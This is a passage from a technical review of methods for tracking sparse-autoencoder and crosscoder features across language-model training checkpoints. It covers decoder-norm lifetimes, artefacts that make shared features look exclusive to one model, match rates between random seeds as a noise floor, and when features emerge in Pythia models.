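Lindsey and colleagues point out that training separate autoencoders of the same width would take as much computation in total as training a crosscoder. But the autoencoders can be trained one after another, and a new checkpoint needs only one more autoencoder, while a crosscoder would need retraining. A crosscoder can also use fewer checkpoints. When Ge and colleagues dropped every other checkpoint, leaving 16, the overall trends hardly changed, though they showed less detail over time.

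To test whether a shared dictionary describes each checkpoint less well than a dictionary of its own would, Ge and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint with the same settings. The crosscoder explained about as much variance at each checkpoint with about as many active features, and it had a slightly better trade-off between the two at the final checkpoint. The separate autoencoders might have done better with settings tuned for them. As with warm starts, similar overall scores don't show that each dictionary entry follows a single feature.

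The crosscoders in *Crosscoding Through Time* did worse when their checkpoints were far apart in training. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions usually raised the prediction loss by less than 0.2, but for distant checkpoints the increase reached about 0.35 and more features never fired.

### Reading a row of norms

Suppose a feature has the following decoder norms at ten checkpoints.

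| Step | 0 | 128 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 14,000 | 34,000 | 47,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Ge and colleagues define a feature's *lifetime* as the number of checkpoints at which its norm exceeds 0.3, so this feature has a lifetime of five. By the same cut-off, it emerges at step 2,000, so its norm passed 0.3 between steps 1,000 and 2,000. It peaks at step 14,000 and has faded by the end.

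A feature's lifetime is measured in checkpoints, not training steps, and most of the 32 checkpoints are early. A feature present from step 0 to step 512, or 0.36% of training, would have a lifetime of 11, while one present from step 47,000 to the end, or 67% of training, would have a lifetime of only 8. Ge and colleagues report that most emergent features persist for more than 60% of checkpoints. If that means 60% of all 32, a feature that appears after step 2,000 can't reach that threshold even if it never fades.

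The 0.3 cut-off has another problem, which follows from a point that He and colleagues make about their crosscoder. If we double a feature's code on every token and halve its decoder vector at every checkpoint, the reconstructions stay the same, and so do the gate and the penalty, because both depend only on the product of code and norm. The same is true of Ge and colleagues' crosscoder. But the norms in the table would all halve, and the feature would emerge at step 5,000 with a lifetime of three. Only the peak would stay at step 14,000. So only the shape of a norm curve is meaningful, not its height. Dividing each row by its maximum solves this, and Ge and colleagues do so in their plots of norms over time, but they define lifetime on the norm itself. The size of the resulting error depends on how much peak norms vary between features.

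Norms also depend on what else is in the residual stream, because Ge and colleagues scale the activations of every checkpoint to the same average length. In a GPT-2 model, they found that the vectors encoding a token's position are larger at the start of training than those encoding the token itself, and make up most of that length. The initialization features therefore have small norms at first and peak later, partly because the position vectors' share shrinks.

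For just two checkpoints, $t_1$ and the later $t_2$, the usual measure is the *relative decoder norm*,

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{t_2}\|}{\|d_i^{t_1}\| + \|d_i^{t_2}\|}.$$

The ratio is 0 for a feature that exists only at the earlier checkpoint, 1 for one that exists only at the later checkpoint, and 0.5 for one that is equally strong at both. For steps 1,000 and 14,000 in the table, it is 1.00/1.25 = 0.8. Rescaling a feature multiplies both norms by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

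The cut-off for calling a feature exclusive to one model is a convention. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) requires a ratio above 0.95 or below 0.05, which means the weaker norm is less than about a nineteenth of the stronger. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different ratio and allows the weaker norm to be up to a fifth of the stronger. *Crosscoding Through Time* also defines the relative norm, but relies mainly on a counterpart based on each feature's effect on predictions.

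### Does the norm measure presence?

For each feature of a 6,144-feature crosscoder on Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues correlated the decoder norms with the errors of their linear probes across checkpoints. The average correlation was −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153, so a feature's norm is usually higher at checkpoints where a probe can detect the feature with less error.

This is good evidence that the norm tracks whether the information is present in linear form. It is weaker evidence that the norm shows exactly when the information appears, because a feature that is absent early and present later will score well as long as both measures jump at roughly the same time.

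### Features that change what they fire on

Suppose a feature fires only on "Monday" early in training and later fires equally strongly on every weekday. A single entry can't represent this, because all the checkpoints share its code. The crosscoder could use one entry for "Monday" throughout and another for the other weekdays, or it could use an early entry for "Monday" and a separate late entry for all weekdays. Neither option shows that the original feature broadened. Minder and colleagues describe the method's inability to distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs as a significant limitation.

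Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder is unlikely to put unrelated features into one entry. If an entry stood for commas at early checkpoints and legal terms at late ones, it would fire on both at every checkpoint where its norm was large. The decoders would then add their vectors to tokens where they don't belong, increasing the error. The entry would also be hard to interpret, and they report that their features don't have this problem.

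That argument works for features that fire on different tokens, but less well for features that overlap. At an early checkpoint, an entry for weekdays might pick up a direction that represents capitalised words in general, since weekdays are capitalised. Examining the texts that activate the entry wouldn't reveal this, because the shared code determines which texts those are.

They also argue that splitting one lasting feature across several entries would waste space in the dictionary, but they did find some cases, which they call rare. In one, three entries in the 98,304-feature crosscoder all fire on long passages of repeated text. Each appears abruptly, lasts for its own continuous stretch of training, and then vanishes abruptly.

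To test whether dictionary size matters, Ge and colleagues searched crosscoders of different sizes for similar features, using a cosine similarity above 0.7 between decoder directions. At each checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was active, whatever the dictionary size, but larger dictionaries contained more of them in total. So the model seems to have represented the pattern throughout, while the larger crosscoders divided its history among more features. Ge and colleagues suggest that the firing pattern changed slightly over training, enough to justify separate features. Most of the split features fire often.

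The loss does little to prevent this, as an argument by Minder and colleagues shows for two models. Suppose a feature fires at strength $\alpha$ in both. One shared entry costs the same under the L1 penalty as two entries that each serve one model:

$$\alpha\left(\|d^1\| + \|d^2\|\right) = \alpha\left(\|d^1\| + 0\right) + \alpha\left(0 + \|d^2\|\right).$$

Ge and colleagues' penalty is also a sum of separate terms for each entry at each checkpoint, so one entry that lasts for 32 checkpoints incurs the same penalty as two that cover 16 each. The reconstructions are also identical. Only the limited number of entries discourages splitting one entry into two, and it does so less as the dictionary grows.

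Each split adds a false death and a false birth. Ge and colleagues measured feature lifetimes in the 98,304-feature crosscoder, where splits should be most common, so splitting probably made the measured lifetimes too short.

### Shared features that look specific to one model

Minder and colleagues call this kind of split *latent decoupling*. They also describe *complete shrinkage*, in which the penalty removes a feature from the model where it is weaker, as in the earlier case with $s = 0.1$. Both artefacts make a shared feature look specific to one model.

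They looked for these artefacts in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by comparing the base version with the version tuned for chat. By decoder norm, an L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. To test such a feature, they took its decoder vector from the chat model and found the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations $x_{\text{base}}$:

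$$\beta_{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{\text{tokens}} \left\| \beta\, z_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \right\|^2.$$

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_{\text{chat}}$. A ratio $\beta_{\text{base}}/\beta_{\text{chat}}$ near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. The test can also separate the two artefacts. After complete shrinkage, the missing feature is in the base model's reconstruction error. After latent decoupling, it is in the reconstruction, where other entries represent it instead. Most of the 3,176 features failed at least one of these tests.

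Their remedy is *BatchTopK*, a variant of TopK that picks the largest contributions across a whole batch of text. It has no penalty that pushes small norms to zero, and a split feature takes up two of the picked places instead of one. With this crosscoder, the norms became informative. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model and added them to the base model's activations, half at a time. The half with the more extreme norm ratios closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions at the start of its responses, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the more extreme half did no better than the other half.

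BatchTopK has the opposite bias, favoring an entry that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) counters this by reserving some entries for each model. In artificial data with 2,048 known features, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version recovered more of the exclusive features but usually produced more false positives.

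Exclusive features can be poor ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that they fired about ten times as often as shared features and often mixed unrelated contexts. In artificial data, this happened only when the dictionary had few entries relative to the number of true features. An exclusive feature helps to reconstruct only one model, so it has to fire more often to be worth a dictionary entry. When the researchers set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 entries as shared and gave them a much lower penalty, most of the exclusive features became interpretable.

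Reserving entries for each model is simple with two models but not with 32 checkpoints, because a feature could exist over any of 528 runs of consecutive checkpoints.

It isn't clear how much these artefacts affect the Pythia results, since Ge and colleagues' gate and penalty differ from both versions that Minder and colleagues tested. Complete shrinkage should be mild, because the penalty with the published $\lambda$ of 0.3 erases only contributions shorter than about 0.15, or somewhat longer ones for features that fire often. These are small compared with the average activation in Pythia-160M, which has a length of about 28 after scaling.

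The probes are some evidence against both artefacts. They use the model's activations directly, so they would still detect a feature that the crosscoder had wrongly dropped at some checkpoint. That feature would have a low probe error but a norm near zero at that checkpoint, and many such cases would have weakened the correlation of −0.867. But the probe test used the smallest dictionary, where splitting should be least common, and the main results for Pythia-160M come from a dictionary 16 times as large.

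## How much do dictionaries differ when the model has not changed?

Suppose a dictionary for step 10,000 and a dictionary for step 20,000 share a quarter of their features. The model may have changed a great deal between those steps, or two dictionaries may share only about a quarter of their features even when the model has not changed. To distinguish these explanations, researchers run a control: they train two dictionaries on the same checkpoint, vary only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights, and match the features by the usual rule. The match rate is the *noise floor* for comparisons between checkpoints, and it is often far below 100%.

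### Match rates between seeds

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose measured how much two dictionaries for the same model differ in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK autoencoders on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They ran Hungarian matching twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions (the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$). A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 were shared.

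Many of the features without a partner had clear meanings, so they weren't simply failures of training. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. A single dictionary therefore lacks many features that training with another seed would have produced.

Smaller dictionaries tend to agree more. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared seeds at three dictionary widths on text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an extremely small dictionary of 15 features for the reasoning model ORZ-7B. All the rates below use a cosine cut-off of 0.7.

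| Source | Activations | Dictionary size | Match rate between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
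| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Gemma and Llama models of 1–2 billion parameters | 9,216 to 18,432 | 1.1–3.9% |

The last row doesn't fit the trend, and the training data is a likelier cause than the matching rule. The dictionaries in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reused activations from 1.5 million tokens many times, and Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from different seeds share more features after longer training. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* also counts only mutual nearest neighbours, but this strict rule probably explains little of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same rate when they replaced Hungarian matching with each feature's nearest neighbour.

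These rates all compare directions, so they don't apply to methods that match features by when they fire. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that two features can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. For example, two dictionaries might each split weekdays into two entries that share one direction. The "Monday" entry of one would then point the same way as the "Friday" entry of the other. Two features can also fire together but have different directions. Stecher and colleagues match features by correlating their activations, so their study needs a noise floor measured by correlation.

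Comparing features by their effects on the model also requires a baseline for an unchanged model. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from an image model, then separately removed the matching feature found by a dictionary trained with a different seed. The second removal counted as reproducing the first if the two changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matched pairs met this criterion, compared with none when Li shuffled the matches.

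### Which features come back

An average match rate doesn't show whether every feature is somewhat unreliable or some are reliable and others aren't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a billion tokens of training in the same order. For each feature $i$ of one dictionary, they estimated a *reappearance probability*:

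$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7 \right\}.$$

A feature's probability is the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain at least one similar decoder direction. A feature is *stable* if this probability is at least 0.95 (91 or more of the 95 dictionaries) and *unstable* if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). The average over all features was about 0.75, which is also the expected match rate between two seeds in this setting. About half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable, with relatively few near the middle of the range.

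Stable features contribute much more to the reconstruction than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effect of deleting some stable features from the reconstruction with that of deleting four times as many unstable ones. They deleted more unstable features because those fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable features). Deleting the unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised the model's prediction loss only modestly. Deleting the stable features lowered the explained variance and raised the loss much more.

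Unstable features also tend to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically written explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Seed noise alone would therefore make spelling features seem to appear and disappear between checkpoints more than phrase features. Without a seed control, one could mistake this for the model representing spelling less as it trains.

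An unstable feature may still reflect something real in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a dictionary's unstable features concentrate in a smaller part of the activation space, and that this part is roughly the same across seeds. They suggest that dictionaries trained with different seeds recover the same region but represent it with different axes. To test whether this could happen, they built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared with nearly every seed, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

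The result for GPT-2 is less clear-cut than the one for the artificial data. Measured by effective rank, the unstable features spread over 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. That is still 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. The paper also doesn't claim that every unstable feature arises this way. But if many do, a feature that disappears between two checkpoints may just mean that the later dictionary uses different axes for information the model still represents.

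### The floor depends on the layer and the training method

Training dictionaries for longer makes their features more stable, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

Wider dictionaries can agree more or less than narrower ones, depending on the layer. In Pythia-160M, widening the dictionaries from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% at layer 7 but lowered it from 14% to 5% at layer 4. A noise floor measured at one layer therefore can't be used for another, even in the same model.

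How much dictionaries agree across seeds also depends on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries, even with a similar number of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found L1 dictionaries more stable. They compared an L1 dictionary with 91 active features per token to a TopK dictionary with 32. The two explained about as much variance (0.856 and 0.862), but 0.6% of the L1 features were unstable, compared with 5.3% of the TopK features.

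Song and colleagues found the opposite in 2025, as Brzozowski and Chung note in *Ablating Archetypes* (2026). The disagreement may come partly from how many features never fire and whether a study counts them. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung raised agreement between seeds by requiring the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1.

### Seeds barely agree on an untrained model

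Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply and unstable features dominated across a wide range of cosine cut-offs.

Automatic explanations didn't reveal the problem. In the usual test, a language model uses a feature's explanation to predict which texts activate that feature. Features from the random model could still score well. A feature at an early checkpoint can therefore have a convincing explanation even if a dictionary trained with another seed wouldn't contain it.

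This matters for any study that starts at step 0, when the model's weights are random. If the result carries over to Pythia, dictionaries for step 0 and step 1,000 would share few features even if the model kept everything it had at the start. The noise floor probably rises at some point during training, but measurements of only the random and finished models don't show when, so researchers need to measure it at every checkpoint they compare.

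### Agreement that comes from a shared start

Two dictionaries can also agree more than they should because their decoders started out identical. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed *archetypal* autoencoders, which build every decoder direction as a weighted average of typical activations, and reported that these autoencoders were more stable across runs. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the decoders were identical before training began, because the typical activations came from k-means clustering that gave the same cluster centres each time.

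To find out where the agreement came from, they gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same k-means initialization. The table shows their results for layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Distance is one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over matched features.

| Autoencoder | Starting decoder | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | Same cluster centres | 0.170 |
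| Ordinary | Same cluster centres | 0.112 |

When both types of autoencoder had the same start, runs of the ordinary one agreed more closely than runs of the archetypal one. In another experiment, the archetypal autoencoders also started from random decoders. After 50 million tokens, the distance between their runs was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary autoencoders. The agreement had come from the shared start, and the archetypal constraint slowed convergence. These results cover one layer of one language model with default settings, though in a small test on an image model the agreement also came from the shared start.

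Brzozowski and Chung use *stability* to mean that runs agree at the end of training, and *stabilization* to mean that runs differ at first and then converge. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features.

They also warn that cosine similarities can be too high when activations share a large average. Subtracting the average activation reduced the average cosine similarity between cluster centres in Pythia-160M from 0.36 to about zero.

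A shared initialization can influence dictionaries for a long time. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured the share of features in one dictionary that had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For dictionaries trained from different seeds, this share rose during training and reached 19.8% after 200 million activations. For two dictionaries with the same initialization but a different data order, it fell during training, but only to 30.0%.

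The same effect may explain an odd result in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. Two dictionaries for the same model matched on less than 4% of their features, but a dictionary for the original model and one for a lightly pruned copy matched on 50–80%. Pruning a model shouldn't make its dictionaries more alike, yet the paper takes this gap as confirmation that it measures real effects of pruning. The study used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between models, so those dictionaries probably had the same starting weights. If so, the right baseline would be the match between two dictionaries of the unpruned model that also share starting weights, and it could be much higher than 4%.

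### What this means for warm starts

Xu and colleagues initialise each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one, so neighbouring dictionaries are identical before training. Most updates then use 15 million tokens, far fewer than the 200 million activations after which the effect of a shared initialisation was still visible. The starting dictionary has also already been trained, so its entries are likely to change even less. Agreement between neighbouring dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that the model kept its features.

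Two dictionaries can perform equally well with different features, as the earlier rotation example showed. So although the last dictionary in Xu and colleagues' chain performs as well as one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint, the two may still have different features.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trained dictionaries to preserve the model's output, and dictionaries trained from different seeds did so with quite different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries trained on less data matched a reference dictionary on several metrics, but the paper's subtitle states that "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

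Xu and colleagues could more easily defend their findings of change than their findings of stability. Warm-starting makes dictionaries look more alike, so any drift along the chain appears despite that bias. Some of the drift could still come from the autoencoder, which keeps learning as it sees more data. To check, one could continue training a copy of the dictionary on the same checkpoint, with fresh text and the usual number of tokens. The language model is fixed in this test, so it can't cause any change in the copy.

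### From a match rate to a survival rate

Suppose dictionaries trained with different seeds match on 30% of their features when they come from the same checkpoint and 24% when they come from different checkpoints. Only 30% would have matched even if the model hadn't changed, so we can't conclude from the 24% match that 24% of the features survived and 76% disappeared.

The simplest correction is to divide by the floor. If a share $s$ of the features survives, and each survivor has the same chance $f$ of finding its match, the expected match rate is $m = sf$. Then

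$$s = \frac{m}{f} = \frac{0.24}{0.30} = 0.8.$$

By this estimate, 80% of the features survived. But the estimate assumes that the features most likely to reappear across seeds are as likely to survive training as the rest. That is a strong assumption, since stable and unstable features differ in what they respond to and how often they fire.

In a hypothetical dictionary of 1,000 features, 250 reappear with every seed, and each of the other 750 reappears with one seed in 15. If the model does not change, the expected number of matches is 250 + 50 = 300, which gives the floor of 30%.

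| What happened to the model | Survivors among the 250 | Survivors among the 750 | Expected matches | True survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 250 | 750 | 250 + 50 = 300 | 100% |
| Both groups lost a fifth | 200 | 600 | 200 + 40 = 240 | 80% |
| Mostly unreliable features disappeared | 240 | 0 | 240 + 0 = 240 | 24% |
| Only reliable features disappeared | 190 | 750 | 190 + 50 = 240 | 94% |

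The last three rows all have a match rate of 24%, but their true survival rates range from 24% to 94%. The match rate equals the survival rate only in the extreme case where every feature that seeds rarely recover has disappeared.

Dividing by the floor also assumes that the floor is the same at both checkpoints. If it were 20% at the earlier checkpoint and 40% at the later one, the same calculation would give a survival rate of 120% using the earlier floor and 60% using the later one. It also assumes that features that disappeared never match anything by chance.

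A study that compares independent dictionaries therefore needs several seeds at every checkpoint, with the same width, training budget and matching rule throughout. Comparisons between checkpoints should pair dictionaries with different seeds. The spread between seed pairs shows whether a gap of six percentage points is more than noise. For Stecher and colleagues' design, three seeds would mean 84 dictionaries per model instead of 28, which is feasible at 256,000 tokens each.

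With several seeds, a researcher can also avoid the division by estimating the probability that each feature reappears across seeds at the earlier checkpoint, keeping only the reliable features, and looking for those at the later checkpoint. In the example, the match rate among the 250 reliable features would be 80%, 96% or 76% in the three scenarios, which equals their survival rate. This works only if the later checkpoint's dictionaries also recover those features reliably, and it leaves the survival of the other 750 unknown.

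## Which features exist before training, and when do the others appear?

Ge and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen features across Pythia's checkpoints, and most of the curves had one of two shapes. *Initialization features* already have a substantial norm at step 0. Their norms drop suddenly near step 128, recover, and then decline slowly for the rest of training. *Emergent features* start with norms near zero, and most start to grow around step 1,000. The same shapes appear in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, in two more Pythia-160M runs with other seeds, and when the crosscoder is trained on educational web pages instead of general text.

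### What an untrained model contains

Features that exist at initialization mostly concern single tokens. They make up most features in layers 0 and 1 of Pythia-160M. In layer 6 and most other middle layers, these features and those that appear during training are both common.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models had either their trained weights, their step-0 weights, or new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In a control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred. A language model then wrote explanations for a sample of features and used them to judge which highlighted tokens activated each feature. In the larger models, these explanations worked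 about as well for random weights as for trained ones, but in the control they were close to useless. Features of a random model can therefore be easy to explain simply because each token has a fixed vector.

The random models' features were simpler, however. For each feature, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of its activation over tokens,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $v$ in the feature's strongest examples. The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and $\log m$ for one that fires equally on $m$ tokens. In trained models it rose from layer to layer. In random models it was usually lower and didn't rise, so even deep layers had features for one or a few tokens.

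A random network separates tokens because its random weights don't erase the differences between their vectors. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few sparse features plus noise, $x = Mz + e$. Multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WM)z + We,$$

which has the same sparse code $z$ and different directions. An MLP also applies a nonlinearity, so this argument doesn't cover it fully. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that the outputs of a small random MLP still had a sparse description, even when its inputs were Gaussian noise. Some of the structure in a random transformer may therefore come from the network and not from the text. They leave open which source matters more.

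Features for broader categories should have smaller decoder norms at initialization. Suppose the untrained model gives each token an unrelated random vector of length 1. If a feature fires equally often on $m$ tokens, its decoder can only learn the average of their vectors, which has a length of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. At step 0, a feature for "Monday" would have a norm of 1, one for all seven days of the week about 0.38, and one for a hundred different nouns about 0.1. Whether a crosscoder feature counts as an initialization feature therefore depends partly on how many tokens it covers.

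This may also explain why dictionaries trained with different seeds barely matched when Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights. The model has about 50,000 tokens with unrelated vectors, far more than the 16,384 entries in their main dictionaries, so many different selections and groupings of tokens would work about equally well. A crosscoder is more constrained because each entry should also be useful at later checkpoints.

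Ge and colleagues don't explain the drop near step 128. It may occur because all activations temporarily become more alike. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds that effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which activations spread, collapses early in training and then expands in both Pythia and OLMo models. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the hidden states of different tokens are nearly parallel during long loss plateaus. If a large shared component dominates every activation, the part that distinguishes tokens is a smaller share of the total. Token features would appear to shrink because Ge and colleagues scale every checkpoint's activations to the same average length. Subtracting the average activation before scaling would test this. The scaling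 could also explain the slow decline later in training, since emergent features take up a growing share of that fixed length.

### How long emergent features last

In Ge and colleagues' data, most emergent features persist for more than 60% of checkpoints. If that percentage is of all 32 checkpoints, most of these features must have passed the norm cut-off by about step 2,000 and hardly faded since. If it counts only the checkpoints after a feature formed, we can't infer from it when the features formed.

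Even within one model, the onset isn't the same for every feature, and some features appear only late in training. There is also little evidence from other model families. Ge and colleagues found the same two phases in a GPT-2 model from Stanford but couldn't test BLOOM or OLMo, because neither has public checkpoints from early enough in training.

### Do statistics come before features?

The training loss falls rapidly before most emergent features appear. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which (the statistical learning phase), and only then forms sparse features (the feature learning phase).

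To test the first part, they compared the true frequency of each token, $Q(x)$, with the frequency that the model predicts overall, $P(x)$, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

This *unigram* divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The *bigram* version compares $P(x_i \mid x_{i-1})$ with $Q(x_i \mid x_{i-1})$, the distributions of a token given the one before it. On 10 million tokens of text, both divergences fell to low values early in training.

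A low divergence doesn't show that the model relies on these simple statistics, since a perfect language model would also match them on average. The loss is more informative. A model that ignores context and always predicts $P$ has an expected loss of

$$H(Q) + D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P),$$

where $H(Q) = -\sum_x Q(x)\log Q(x)$ is the entropy of the true frequencies. Its loss can't go below $H(Q)$. A model that uses only the current token has a lower limit, the entropy of the next token given the current one. Ge and colleagues found that the loss approached these limits at about the time the divergences levelled off. Together, the two results are good evidence that the model was making little use of wider context.

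Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found a similar order in 1,418 saved models, including some built on Mamba and RWKV, two alternatives to the transformer. They correlated the log-probability that each model gave to a word with the word's *n-gram* log-probability, which depends only on the preceding $n-1$ words. During training, the correlation peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and then for longer sequences of up to five words. As the correlations with longer sequences rose, those with shorter ones fell.

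These results support an early statistical phase, but they don't show that it ends when features begin to form. The models continue to learn longer n-grams after the shorter ones. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* also finds that n-gram memorization peaks while the representations are expanding, not before. The distinction between statistics and features is also blurry, because a feature that fires after a particular word is one way to learn which words follow that word.

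### What feature dimensionality measures

For the second part of their account, Ge and colleagues measured how much room each feature has in the activation space. At a given checkpoint, the *dimensionality* of feature $i$ is

$$D_i = \frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j)^2},$$

where $d_i$ is its decoder vector, $\hat{d}_i$ is the same vector scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including $i$. Overlap with other features makes the denominator larger and the dimensionality smaller.

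In two dimensions, two perpendicular vectors each have a dimensionality of 1, for a total of 2. Three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, each have a dimensionality of $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$, so their total is also 2. If the three vectors are parallel, each has a dimensionality of $\tfrac13$ and the total is 1. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

In both Pythia models, the total dimensionality of the features fell and then rose around the time emergent features appeared. In Pythia-160M, it ended at about 70% of the model's 768 dimensions. It stayed lower in Pythia-6.9B, probably because that crosscoder has few features relative to the size of the space. Ge and colleagues conclude that initialization features start in weak superposition and are then compressed to make room for emergent features.

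The fall and rise fit the collapse and expansion that others measured without a dictionary. But a high total isn't a sign of learned features. Suppose 10,000 decoder vectors of equal length point in random directions in 768 dimensions. The squared cosine between any two averages $1/768$, so

$$\sum_i D_i \approx \frac{10{,}000}{1 + 9{,}999/768} \approx 713,$$

or 93% of the maximum, which is more than the trained model reaches. The measure therefore shows that the decoder vectors bunched together and later spread out again. It doesn't show why, or that the compression made room for anything.

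Dimensionality also weights features differently from effective rank. It doesn't depend on how often a feature fires, whereas effective rank depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary strongly. In layer 5 of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues found that the effective rank of the activations fell from 220 at step 10,000 to 55 at the end of training, although Ge and colleagues' decoder vectors in the next layer spread over hundreds of dimensions.

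### Births between separate dictionaries

Stecher and colleagues also find that most of the change comes early. They estimate that features form, die and reorganise about 40 times as fast per step in the first 1% of training as afterwards.

Much of this ratio could come from the spacing of their checkpoints. The first interval covers 1,000 steps, and the other five cover 142,000 in total. If noise in the autoencoders produced the same number of apparent births in every interval, the rate per step would still be $142/5 \approx 28$ times as high in the first interval as in the rest.

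Their event counts, which the table gives in thousands, are better evidence. Each event is one token position on which a new or dying feature fires, so features that fire often contribute more to the counts.

| Steps | Intervals | Births, 160M | Births, 410M | Deaths, 160M | Deaths, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 1 | 1,288 | 1,414 | 225 | 306 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 1 | 154 | 287 | 77 | 115 |
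| 10,000–143,000 | 4 | 91 | 82 | 366 | 136 |

Feature births fell by a factor of eight in Pythia-160M and five in Pythia-410M from the first interval to the second. Each count comes from comparing just two checkpoints, so the spacing between checkpoints can't explain the fall. The count for the first interval may still be too high, because dictionaries trained from different seeds agreed so little on an untrained GPT-2.

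### When the carriers appear

Stecher and colleagues call their long-lived features *carriers*. By step 1,000, 37 of the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 29 of the 49 in Pythia-410M already exist. Pythia-160M's loss is still above 5 nats at that step, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training.

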